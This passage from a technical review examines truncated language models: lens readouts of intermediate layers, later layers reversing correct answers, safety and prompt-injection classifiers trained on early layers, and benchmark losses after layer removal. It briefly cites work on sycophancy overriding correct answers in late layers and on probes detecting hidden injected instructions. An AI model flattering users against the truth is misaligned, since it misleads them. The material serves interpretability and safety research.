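A layer's importance was measured by its influence on later positions. With 20 problems at each level, the score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or the number of steps in multi-step factual questions.

Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that models use more layers for more complex predictions. The two results are compatible because the depth score measures which layers influence later positions, while the lens measures the layer at which the current answer becomes readable. A hard problem and an easy one can involve the same layers even though a noun becomes readable at a later layer than "the". The lens result is more relevant to truncation because the depth score provides little information about the last steps of the current prediction.

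Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a cut at 60% of the smaller model's depth corresponds more closely to a cut at 60% of the larger model's depth than to one at the same layer number. Matching relative depth is a reasonable starting point when moving an experiment to a larger model, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

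### Correct answers that later layers reverse

In most of these experiments, intermediate predictions differ from the final one because the model's computation is incomplete. Sometimes the prediction at an intermediate layer is correct and later layers change it to a wrong one.

Sandmann and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero on chess puzzles in which one line of play is clearly best. They called a puzzle forgotten if an intermediate layer solved it but the final output did not. Using selection criteria from earlier work on whether the network looks ahead, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Similar criteria gave 23,601 puzzles that the full network solved, so forgotten puzzles are not rare.

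The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles. In 68.3%, the final output chose a quiet move (one without a check or a capture) instead. Leela also has a separate output that estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of these puzzles it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the chosen one. In 63.4% of cases, the correct move was still ranked first after the last attention sublayer, so the final MLP must have displaced it.

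Sandmann and colleagues attribute the reversals to a preference for safe play that grows stronger in the late layers. To test this, they made the network respond less to the opponent's threats by adding a vector to the residual stream just before the last layer. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This is good evidence that the preference is a cause of the reversals, although it doesn't show how the final layer implements the preference.

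Removing the last of Leela's fifteen layers makes it better at a particular class of puzzles but far weaker overall. A preference for safety is usually sensible in chess, and the full network plays much better than any truncated version. When each network always played its top move, the full one had an Elo rating of 2268 and the one without its last layer had 1670. Under the standard Elo formula, the weaker network should score about 3% against the stronger one.

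Character counting may be a similar case in language models. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 3 models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with counts of 1, 2 and 3 equally common. Most models did little better than chance. The Qwen and Gemma models usually answered "1", and the LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly. Yet a simple classifier could recover the count from the residual stream at the end of the word, with more than 80% accuracy at most layers.

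Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to track the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, they estimate that the second-to-last MLP suppressed the correct answer by about 4% of the probability, the last attention sublayer by 9% and the last MLP by 8%. In LLaMA3.2-3B, almost all the suppression came from the last MLP, at about 7.5%. Larger models and instruction-tuned versions showed similar patterns.

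These results are weaker evidence of reversal than the chess results. A gap can grow from 10 to 30 percentage points without the correct answer ever having ranked first. The measurements also cover only about 100 prompts, all of which the model got wrong. A shift towards "1" in the last layers would help Qwen on words where the correct count is 1, so the experiment does not show that removing those layers would make it count better overall.

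An earlier example comes from prompts with misleading demonstrations, which are worked examples with wrong answers. A prompt might show several mislabelled film reviews and then ask for the label of a new one. According to Sandmann and colleagues' summary, *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), by Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, found that correct answers could be read at intermediate layers but the misleading demonstrations overrode them in late layers. Belrose and colleagues extended the result to other models with the tuned lens. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2026), also cited by Sandmann and colleagues, describes a similar late override by sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

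### Why higher accuracy can mean lower fidelity

If later layers replace correct answers with wrong ones, a truncated model can be more accurate than the full model. Any such gain means the two models disagree on some inputs. For example, if truncation raises accuracy from 70% to 76%, they disagree on at least 6% of inputs.

The share of answers that change can be much higher than the change in accuracy, because gains and losses partly cancel. This happened in the steering experiment on Leela, although that experiment changed the network's activations and did not remove any layers. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering solved 519 that the network had missed and lost 129 that it had solved. Accuracy rose by 3.9 percentage points, but the result changed on 6.5% of the puzzles. The 6.5% leaves out any puzzles where the network switched from one wrong move to another.

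If Leela does not play a winning queen sacrifice but its truncated version does, the truncated version cannot be used to explain why the full model does not play it. Similarly, a language model that copies a false demonstration does so in its later layers, so a version without those layers no longer shows the behaviour.

A truncated model can be less accurate than the full model overall and still get important cases right that the full model gets wrong. Without its last layer, the chess network Leela plays much worse but solves some puzzles that the full network misses. A researcher who looked only at average results would not see this.

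### Whether the readout is to blame

In all these results, a truncated model might disagree with the full one only because the unembedding is the wrong decoder for intermediate layers, in which case a better decoder could remove the disagreement.

The objection is partly right. The tuned lens improves on the plain lens without changing any of the model's layers, so the performance it recovers must have been lost in the plain lens's readout. The choice of lens can also reverse a conclusion. Gupta and colleagues found that rare tokens dominate the early-layer predictions under the plain lens, while common tokens dominate them under the tuned lens.

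They also tested whether training the lens had created the preference for common tokens. When they retrained it with the word "the" counting for a thousandth of its usual weight in the loss, "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. They found that the tuned lens gives each token about the same average probability as the final layer does, so it does not overrate common tokens on average.

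This second finding can be true even though common tokens take more than 75% of the top predictions. Suppose a lens gives "the" a probability of 5% at every position and gives every other token less. "The" is then the top prediction everywhere. The full model might give "the" a probability of 90% at one position in twenty and about 0.5% elsewhere. Its average probability is still about 5%, but it is the top prediction at only one position in twenty.

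The example also suggests that common tokens at the top of an early layer's predictions may mean only that an affine map can extract little information about the context from hₖ. Even if hₖ held no such information, a tuned lens could learn to output general word frequencies through bₖ alone. Gupta and colleagues describe these early predictions as guesses that the model makes. The lens results are consistent with that description, but they are equally consistent with the model making no prediction at all in its first layers.

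If a learned affine map reproduces the full model's answers on new text, layer k holds enough information for those answers in a form that an affine map can use. If the map fails, the information may still be there. For example, suppose the answer is "yes" when two features in the residual stream have the same sign and "no" when their signs differ. An affine map cannot compute this, because neither feature alone predicts the answer, but a later MLP could.

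A lens can read a prediction from an intermediate layer even if the model doesn't use the information in the same way. To test this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the residual stream that most affect the tuned lens and removed them from the model's own activations. Removing these directions also tended to have a large effect on the model's output. The lens is therefore unlikely to depend mainly on features that the model ignores, although it may do so for particular prompts.

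A further difficulty is that a map trained to match the full model can learn to do part of the missing layers' work. Suppose that at layer k, a chess network's residual stream contains x, the evidence that a move wins, and y, which is 1 if the move is a sacrifice and 0 otherwise. The last layer subtracts 2y, so the full network's margin for the move is x − 2y. For a winning sacrifice with x = 1 and y = 1:

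| Readout | Margin | Plays the sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lens at layer k | x = +1 | Yes |
| Lens trained to match the full network | x − 2y = −1 | No |
| Full network | x − 2y = −1 | No |

The trained lens matches the full network's predictions, as a researcher would want from a stand-in, but it does so because it learned the subtraction that the last layer used to perform. Someone who analysed only the first k layers would find a network that favours the sacrifice and would miss the step that rejects it. Sandmann and colleagues avoided learned lenses because the training objective penalises the disagreements they wanted to study.

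Some reversals between intermediate and final predictions are still visible with a learned lens. A tuned lens is trained mostly on ordinary prose, where prompts with deliberately wrong demonstrations are probably rare, so it gets little training on how the later layers process them. This may be why Belrose and colleagues could still use it to study such prompts. For the same reason, a lens can match the full model closely on general text but poorly on a researcher's own task.

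An untrained readout raises the opposite worry, that an apparent reversal might be an accident of decoding. Several results from the chess network count against this. Its intermediate layers play coherent chess, and their strength generally rises with depth. Sandmann and colleagues also studied forgotten puzzles where the correct move ranked first just before the last layer and separate tests had shown that the network was looking ahead. When they blocked a single attention link that carries information from a later move in the winning line to the first one, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In those cases, at least, the intermediate answer depended on the network's own calculation of what would happen next.

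## Classifiers trained on a truncated model

A researcher who needs a truncated model only to sort texts into a few classes can discard the unembedding and train a small classifier in its place. The model runs up to layer k with its weights frozen, and the classifier receives hₖ at the last token, where attention may have gathered information from the whole text. For two classes, a linear classifier computes:

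score = w · hₖ + b

The classifier answers "unsafe", for example, when the score is positive. Training adjusts only the vector w and the number b, so a classifier that reads a residual stream 896 numbers wide has 897 trained parameters. Researchers call such a classifier a probe when they use it to find out what a layer encodes.

Because the layers stay frozen, hₖ is the same vector the full model computes at layer k. This is not true after healing, a short fine-tuning run that follows layer removal. The meaning of a classifier's score depends on what the classifier learned to predict. The tuned lens learns to match the full model's output, but most of the classifiers below learn labels from a dataset.

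### Safety classification with fewer layers

In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers at each layer of several small models, including the general chat model Qwen 2.5 Instruct and Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to judge whether messages are safe. They used 2,500 messages from a collection of harmful requests as the unsafe class and 2,500 from a collection of ordinary conversations as the safe class. They trained on 5 to 3,000 examples and tested on about 1,700.

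The table gives the highest F1 score at selected layers. F1 combines the share of flagged messages that are unsafe with the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags. F1 is usually close to accuracy on a balanced test set like this one.

| Model | Layers kept | Share of parameters | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 5 of 24 | 43% | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 12 of 24 | 64% | 0.95 |
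| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 24 of 24 | 100% | 0.95 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 4 of 16 | 41% | 0.94 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 7 of 16 | 56% | 0.96 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 16 of 16 | 100% | 0.94 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9 of 32 | 33% | 0.95 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 12 of 32 | 42% | 0.96 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 32 of 32 | 100% | 0.94 |

GPT-4o, which had no training on these examples, scored 0.82. The classifier on 12 layers of Qwen beat that score with 15 training examples, while the one on all 24 layers needed 35. So the choice of layer mattered more when training data were scarce.

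Sawtell and colleagues conclude that intermediate layers work better than the final one, but the gaps in the table are small. They compared the layers on the same test set they used for the final scores. If 24 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score among them would be about one percentage point too high by chance on 1,700 examples. The intermediate layers' advantage also disappeared when the classifier had to choose among 66 categories. On that task, the final layer scored highest or tied for highest in all three models.

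Llama Guard 3 8B classifies messages itself, so the full model can be compared with the classifier trained on its first 12 layers. The full model scored 0.71 and the classifier scored 0.96. On a balanced test set, a gap this large means the two disagree on more than a fifth of the messages, so the classifier is a poor substitute for Llama Guard.

A second task was to detect prompt injections, which are attempts to make a chatbot depart from its instructions. A classifier on a single layer of Qwen reached 0.96, compared with 0.98 at layer 12 and 0.97 at layer 24. One layer can probably do little more than register which words and short phrases a prompt contains, so wording alone may account for most of the classifier's performance.

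Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this suspicion on other collections of harmful and harmless prompts. They trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases, and its accuracy was mostly above 95%. In the content-safety experiment of Sawtell and colleagues, the safe and unsafe messages also came from different collections, so a classifier could score well by recognising the style of each collection, which would explain why five layers did as well as 24.

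### How the best layer varies

Two studies from 2026 tested a range of layers in newer models. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) used BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers labeled for 14 categories of harm. For each category, they trained a classifier with two flat boundaries, which classifies a text as safe only if its vector falls on the safe side of both.

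In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted their detector only to safe examples. At each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder, grouped the safe examples into clusters, and scored each new example by its distance from the nearest cluster. They report AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe example scores higher than a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

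| Model | Measure | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Accuracy | 81.2% (layer 4) | 89.0% (layer 28) |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct | Accuracy | 91.0% (layers 4 and 24) | 98.5% (layer 30) |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Accuracy | 92.8% (layer 12) | 95.6% (layers 4 and 20) |
| LLaMA3-8B | AUROC | 0.785 (layer 28) | 0.956 (layer 25) |
| GPT-oss-20B | AUROC | 0.842 (layer 22) | 0.966 (layer 20) |
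| Gemma-4-26B | AUROC | 0.807 (layer 20) | 0.963 (layer 12) |

Uehara and colleagues report a spread of about 3 percentage points across layers, but their layer-by-layer results show a spread that small only for the base model, which had no instruction training. In the two instruction-tuned Qwen models, the spread was 7.5 to 8 points. Later layers tended to score higher in both, but the trend was clear in the smaller model and borderline in the larger one, where layer 8 scored 95.2% and layer 24 scored 91.0%.

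In Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct, the classifiers at layers 4 and 24 both averaged 91.0% accuracy but made different errors. The layer 4 classifier wrongly flagged 15.7% of safe texts and missed 2.3% of unsafe ones, compared with 12.1% and 5.9% at layer 24. The two classifiers must therefore have disagreed on some safe texts and some unsafe ones.

Chen and colleagues' results vary sharply between nearby layers. In LLaMA3-8B, AUROC was 0.799 at layer 24, 0.956 at layer 25 and 0.785 at layer 28. Information in the residual stream seems unlikely to appear and vanish that quickly. Part of the explanation may be that they tuned the detector's other settings for layer 25 and reused them at every other layer. Those settings strongly affect the score. At layer 25, comparing examples on 100 autoencoder features instead of 400 lowered the average AUROC over three benchmarks from 0.937 to 0.702. But tuning cannot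 fully explain the differences between layers, because in Gemma-4-26B the layer with the tuned settings scored only 0.828, well below layers 8 and 12.

Their detector also read the last token of a response that the full model had written. A truncated model could produce the same vectors from that text, but the full model would still have to write the response first.

These results give little support for a fixed rule such as "cut at two-thirds of the depth". The best layer can also change with the task. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), probes that detected whether Qwen3.5-9B had read a hidden malicious instruction worked best at a very early layer. For the BeaverTails categories, the best layer of the instruction-tuned 9B model was layer 30.

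A researcher should therefore test many layers for each model and task, and tune the classifier separately at each one. The same study of hidden instructions recommends choosing the layer on a small labelled set separate from the final test set, so that a layer that scores well by chance doesn't inflate the final result. If several layers score about equally well, the shallowest needs the least compute. But the layer that best predicts the labels may not be the one that best predicts what the full model does.

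### Matching the labels and matching the full model

A classifier with a high score on dataset labels shows that a linear map, or whatever form the classifier takes, can decode those labels from hₖ. The full model's decisions never enter the calculation. Suppose a full model sorts 1,000 messages into safe and unsafe and gets 900 right. A classifier on its first k layers also gets 900 right:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
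|---|---|---|---|
| Full model right | 820 | 80 | 900 |
| Full model wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The classifier labels 90% of the examples correctly but repeats only 20 of the full model's 100 errors. A researcher using it to study why the full model makes errors couldn't reproduce the other 80, and would also see 80 errors that the full model doesn't make.

Better training on the labels would make this worse. If the full model is 90% accurate, a classifier that got every label right would agree with it on 90% of messages while repeating none of its errors. So 90% agreement with such a model is no evidence that a classifier has captured anything specific to it.

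In safety work, the labels often describe something other than the model's decision. A dataset label might record whether a request is harmful, while the model decides whether to refuse it. The base model in the experiment of Uehara and colleagues scored between 92.8% and 95.6% on the harm labels, although it had no instruction training to teach it when to refuse. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) similarly reports that simple classifiers separated normal from malicious inputs about equally well in models with and without safety training. If the labels are just as easy to decode from a model that hasn't learned to refuse, decoding them cannot show how another model decides to refuse.

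A model can also represent harm and refusal separately. *SafeSwitch* (2025) describes two boundaries in the hidden states of LLaMa-3.1-8B, one between safe and unsafe requests and one between refusing and complying. The boundaries became nearly perpendicular in deeper layers, so a hidden state could move far across one without moving towards the other. According to *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but*, models whose hidden states distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones may still generate unsafe responses.

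### Training against the full model's answers

To build a stand-in for the full model, a researcher can record the full model's answers on the training texts and train the classifier to predict those answers instead of the labels. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) trains some probes to predict the source dataset's labels and others to predict what the model did, such as whether it produced a harmful response.

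In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) gave Llama3.1-8B multiple-choice questions and let it write an explanation before answering. They used a linear probe on the vector at the last token of the question, after layer 18 of 32, to predict the model's eventual answer. The probe's prediction matched the model's answer on 88% of questions from ARC, a set of school science questions, but the probe did much worse on several other datasets.

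This test is demanding because the explanation can change the answer after the probe has made its prediction. A probe would probably match the model's answer more often if the model answered immediately.

Ashok and May also let the probe decline to predict. On a separate validation set, they looked for the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the remaining predictions matched the model. When the probe's confidence fell below that threshold, the full model wrote out its explanation and answer. On average, the probe was confident enough to answer 37% of the multiple-choice questions. A researcher could let a classifier trained on a truncated model decline in the same way, but any findings would apply only to the examples on which the classifier was confident.

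Classifiers trained on early layers predicted the model's answers poorly, and whether middle or late layers worked better depended on the dataset. Classifiers trained on safety labels often did well within the first quarter of the layers. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a truncated model may have enough layers for a classifier to detect a label and still have too few to predict the full model's answer.

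Even in this design, accuracy can hide disagreement between the probe and the full model. Across 27 datasets, using the probe's confident predictions in place of the model's answers raised average accuracy by 0.46 percentage points. Ashok and May found that the probe tended to mispredict the model's answer on questions the model got wrong, where a mismatch doesn't lower accuracy and can even raise it. The probe was therefore least reliable on the full model's errors, which an interpretability researcher may most want to explain. A researcher could not easily identify those questions in advance, because probes that Ashok and May trained to predict whether the model would answer incorrectly performed close to chance.

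Refusals may be easier to predict. Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) report in *Targeting Alignment* that classifiers built from part of an aligned chat model can approximate the model's refusal decisions.

The final test should include data from a different source than the training data. Wang and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to separate ordinary instructions from one collection of harmful questions. The probes were 99.5% accurate on new examples from the same sources, but they detected 29.0% and 41.7% of the prompts in two other collections, which contained only harmful prompts. Most of their experiments used the last layer, so truncation did not cause the failure.

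They then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of test prompts with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. A probe that had scored 99.5% on the original prompts classified only 20.6% of the harmless versions correctly. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probe had evidently learned how harmful prompts tend to be phrased.

Those probes learned dataset labels, but a probe trained on the full model's answers could take the same shortcut if the model usually refuses prompts with a certain phrasing. A researcher can check for this by leaving one dataset out of training and comparing the classifier's predictions on it with the full model's answers. Ashok and May trained on all the other datasets for a task and tested on the one they had left out. Average accuracy fell by a modest 2.3%, but a stand-in for the full model would also need to match its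 answers on the new data at a high rate, especially where the full model is wrong.

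## Benchmark scores after layers are removed

Researchers most often judge a shortened model by its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many models keep most of their multiple-choice accuracy after losing a quarter or more of their layers, which is the main reason researchers describe later layers as redundant. But in most of the experiments behind that description, researchers removed layers from the interior of the model instead of truncating it. In many, they also retrained the model afterwards, including in early experiments that dropped the top layers of BERT and similar encoders.

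### Truncation with and without the last layer

Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, truncated two Llama 2 models without retraining them. They removed roughly the last tenth, quarter or third of the layers and applied the original readout to the output of the remaining layers. They then repeated the test with the final layer restored, so that the missing layers were in the interior of the model rather than at the end.

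The four benchmarks were MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible ending for a short description. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. The table gives percentage scores for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Layers kept | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC | TruthfulQA | MMLU with last layer put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55.4 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 36.9 | 55.4 |
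| 90% | 54.8 | 71.3 | 51.3 | 37.1 | 27.1 |
| 75% | 53.2 | 53.6 | 40.9 | 42.5 | 25.2 |
| 66% | 51.8 | 46.8 | 37.8 | 45.3 | 19.1 |

Random guessing scores 25% on both MMLU and HellaSwag. With a third of its layers removed, the model kept 88% of its advantage over guessing on MMLU but only 38% on HellaSwag. The model, the cut and the readout were the same both times, so the number of layers a model can lose without a large drop in score depends heavily on the test.

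Part of the gap probably comes from how the two benchmarks are scored. In the usual set-up, the model answers an MMLU question by ranking four letters at one position. HellaSwag scoring compares the probabilities of whole endings, so small errors at many tokens can add up and change the ranking.

TruthfulQA scores rose as layers were removed, and Tyukin and colleagues suggest that reducing the size of a trained model can make it more truthful. A simpler possible explanation is that the damaged model no longer favours the test's wrong answers, which are popular misconceptions that a capable model may rate as likely. It can then gain points without knowing more. The rise also hides part of the drop in the average over the four benchmarks, which fell by 13 points when the most layers were removed, or by 20 points if TruthfulQA is excluded.

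Putting the last layer back made the MMLU score much worse. With only a tenth of its layers removed, the 13-billion-parameter model scored close to chance. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the missing layers below the last one, which disturb the input it receives. The harm was smaller in the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored about the same with or without the last layer once a third of the layers were gone. This comparison covers only MMLU because the other three columns in the experiment's table exactly match those for a different experiment, probably because of a copying error.

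The same study also tested removing only the attention or only the MLPs from the last third of the 13-billion-parameter model's layers. Removing attention lowered the model's average score on four benchmarks from 58.5% to 56.8%, while removing the MLPs lowered it to 48.2%. The small drop from removing attention agrees with Csordás and colleagues' finding that later layers have little effect on later positions in the text. By that depth, attention seems to have gathered most of the information these questions require, but the MLPs are still computing the answer.

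A researcher who mainly wants a faster model could therefore skip attention in the late layers instead of truncating. Skipping attention in a third of the smaller model's layers cut running time by about 21%, compared with 33% for removing whole layers. This is less useful to a researcher who wants fewer parts to analyse, since all the MLPs remain.

### Choosing layers by similarity

Gromov and colleagues produced the best-known evidence that models can lose many layers. They removed interior blocks from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, choosing each block by the smallest-angle rule described earlier. Blocks that included the final layer had nearly the largest angles, so the rule in effect kept that layer.

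As they removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU stayed almost flat and then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The share of layers at which this happened varied by model family:

| Model | Share removed when MMLU collapses |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B, 13B and 70B) | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | about 35% |
| Phi-2 | about 25% |
| Qwen (7B and 14B) | about 20% |

The often-repeated figure of half the layers therefore comes from the most robust family they tested. They suggest that the smaller models may have had more training for their size, which would leave fewer redundant parameters, but did not test this.

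After each removal, Gromov and colleagues healed the model by training a small set of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. Healing improved MMLU accuracy only modestly, but it greatly improved the loss, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. Without healing, the loss jumped at about the same number of removed layers as MMLU accuracy collapsed, whereas with healing it rose slowly and smoothly through that point. A healed model could therefore predict web text fairly well while scoring near chance on MMLU, so a low loss on general text is weak evidence that a shortened model still performs a particular task.

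They compared this procedure with a simpler one that removes the deepest layers except the last. On Llama-2-70B, the simpler method failed quickly without healing, much as in the experiment by Tyukin and colleagues. With healing, the two methods did almost equally well. This suggests that choosing layers by similarity helps mainly by finding layers whose removal leaves the next layer with input it can still use, and that healing compensates for a worse choice.

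Truncation removes every layer above the cut and leaves no gap between the remaining layers, so the similarity scores are a poor guide to where to truncate. A block whose input and output are similar can be easy to remove from the interior even when the layers above it are essential.

Gromov and colleagues also found that removing any layers made Llama-2-70B worse on GSM8K and HellaSwag. Removing 20% of the layers reduced its GSM8K accuracy from 50.0% to 10.6%, while its MMLU score held steady. They concluded that the deeper layers may matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge.

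### What healing recovers

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested whether healing restores generated answers as well as it restores multiple-choice ones in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. If it did, the fall on GSM8K might be only a problem of adjustment. They removed a quarter of the layers from four instruction-tuned models. One method took layers from the end of the stack, which is close to truncation, and the other removed the layers whose input and output were most similar.

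They healed each model on the full model's responses to a set of prompts. This worked better than training on the responses supplied with the dataset, and it suits the aim of imitating the full model. The table shows the average share of the original score that each model kept after healing on the Dolci dataset. The multiple-choice average covers seven benchmarks, and the generated average covers GSM8K, two sets of programming problems and the XSUM summarization task.

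| Model | From the end: multiple choice | From the end: generated | By similarity: multiple choice | By similarity: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 83.4% | 32.7% | 85.9% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.5% | 36.6% | 90.3% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.8% | 26.3% | 80.5% | 46.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.0% | 47.9% | 82.1% | 42.1% |

In Llama, multiple-choice scores barely distinguish the two methods, but scores on generated answers differ greatly. Much of the difference comes from summarization, where the model kept 75% of its XSUM score when the layers to remove were chosen by similarity and 3% when they were taken from the end.

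The table overstates the gap between classification and generation tasks, because a model that guesses still earns points on multiple choice. If a model that scored 60% on four-option questions loses all ability to answer them, it will still score about 25% by guessing, or 42% of its original score. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) recalculated the results after subtracting chance. This reduced the gap by about half, from 27–40 percentage points to 6–25.

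Shrestha and colleagues removed seven or eight layers and then retrained all the remaining weights on about 54,000 GSM8K solutions written by the full model, but accuracy did not return to its original level. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% originally. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% originally, and Mistral's reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

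The same study also examined Minitron, a publicly released model made by removing half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens. After further healing, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K. This is weaker evidence, because Minitron's developers used a different method and reported better results after extra stages of training on mathematics and code. Large-scale training may therefore recover more performance than the training a small laboratory can run.

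Choosing which layers to remove by their effect on the task can help. Shrestha and colleagues repeatedly removed the layer whose removal reduced benchmark performance least, retesting the model each time. After healing, Qwen kept 58% of its GSM8K score with this method, compared with 33% with similarity-based removal. The method did not consistently help Llama or Mistral.

Even if a healed model fully recovers the original's benchmark scores, it no longer shares the original's activations and may solve the same problems in a different way. This may not matter to a company that wants a cheaper model, but a researcher using the healed model to explain the original would have to show again that the two match.

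### Removing one layer at a time

Removing a large block of layers lowers the score without showing which layers mattered, so several studies have removed single layers, without healing. Lad and colleagues had earlier described language models as robust to this kind of deletion. According to *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that models tolerated the removal or reordering of layers on some tasks but were very sensitive to it on multi-step reasoning.

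Nepal and colleagues tested each layer in turn by setting its attention and MLP weights to zero, so that it added nothing to the residual stream. Removing layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B, or layer 15 or 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, lowered accuracy on mathematical problems by 60 to 80%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were 10 to 30%.

The same layers mattered in the base model and in versions that had received instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or training on another model's outputs. They also mattered at every level of problem difficulty. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one model or one set of problems.

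These results set a minimum number of layers that a truncated model must keep for mathematics. Nepal and colleagues number layers from zero, so a truncated Qwen-2.5-7B has to keep the first 24 of its 28 layers to include layer 23, and a truncated Llama-3.1-8B has to keep the first 19 of its 32 to include layer 18. Keeping only these layers is unlikely to be enough, since the full model also has all its later layers when it succeeds.

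The function of the critical layers is less clear. Nepal and colleagues grouped the tokens of a long prompt by the similarity of their vectors and tracked how the groups changed with depth. The groups changed most near the critical layers on mathematics, but changed little on TriviaQA. Nepal and colleagues suggest that these layers relate different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators. They used one prompt per task and describe the analysis as exploratory, so this hypothesis has little evidence yet.

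Shrestha and colleagues asked whether the models had lost the ability to calculate or only the ability to write out a long solution. They gave Llama 200 problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle still lowered accuracy substantially. In longer solutions, the text often stayed fluent while the arithmetic failed. One shortened model correctly worked out that 32 chickens laid 6 eggs each per day and then gave the total as 364.

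The results on code were similar. Without layer 23, Qwen made many more errors in matching brackets. Removing layers often causes repetitive or rambling text, but that did not explain these failures. Mistral rambled after answering when it ran without layer 24, but its scores did not drop.

Single removals had little effect on summarization, but XSUM scores collapsed in some of the healed models that had lost a quarter of their layers. Adding up the effects of single removals is therefore a poor way to predict the effect of a deep cut, and Shrestha and colleagues warn against it.

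HellaSwag scores show the same difference between removing one layer and removing many. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang et al., 2025) found that removing a single middle or late layer of Llama-3.1-8B had a negligible effect on them. In experiments by Gromov et al. and Tyukin et al., which made larger cuts to other models, the scores declined from the start. The comparison is not exact because the models differ, but many small effects could easily add up to a large one.

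Song and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the same MMLU questions with three scoring methods. Two compared answer probabilities, and in the third the model generated text until it reached an answer. When they compared probabilities, only the earliest layers seemed to matter much. When the model generated text, removing middle and deeper layers also lowered scores substantially. Because the questions were the same, a difference in subject matter cannot explain this result.

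One of their single-layer removals is a true truncation, because it removes what they describe as the final layer, layer 35 of Qwen3-8B. This lowered accuracy on GSM8K by more than 50 percentage points. For some attention heads in that layer, disabling that head alone lowered accuracy by about 60 points.

They interpret these heads as reasoning heads. But the last layer's output goes only to the readout, so it can affect later steps of the solution only through the token the model writes. The collapse must therefore come from different token choices. The heads may matter for reasoning or for writing the answer in an acceptable form, and the accuracy score alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

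### The order in which short answers fail

The studies so far changed the task, the answer format and the scoring all at once, which makes it hard to tell why GSM8K fails before MMLU. Wang and Bagci separated these factors. They damaged eight instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in seven ways:

- adding random noise to the weights
- setting random weights to zero
- disabling random MLP neurons
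- removing random layers, but never the first or the last
- removing weights by two methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, that estimate which ones matter least
- storing the weights at lower precision with a method called GPTQ

The experiment removed interior layers without healing. Each model answered 300 questions in each of 16 tasks, including addition, capital cities, MMLU questions and looking up a code in the prompt. Every task came in four formats: choosing among candidate answers by probability, writing the bare answer, writing it inside a small piece of JSON (a structured text format), and writing it twice with a comma between.

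They measured the share of ability that remained after subtracting chance:

remaining ability = (damaged accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 70% to 40%, for example, the model has kept 15 / 45, or a third, of its ability. They then fitted a simple formula to each combination of model and type of damage:

remaining ability ≈ exp(−n × h)

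Here h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the fragility of a given task in a given format. If this formula holds, more damage lowers every score but doesn't change the order in which tasks fail. The formula explained 74–88% of the variation for random layer removal, compared with 90–95% for noise.

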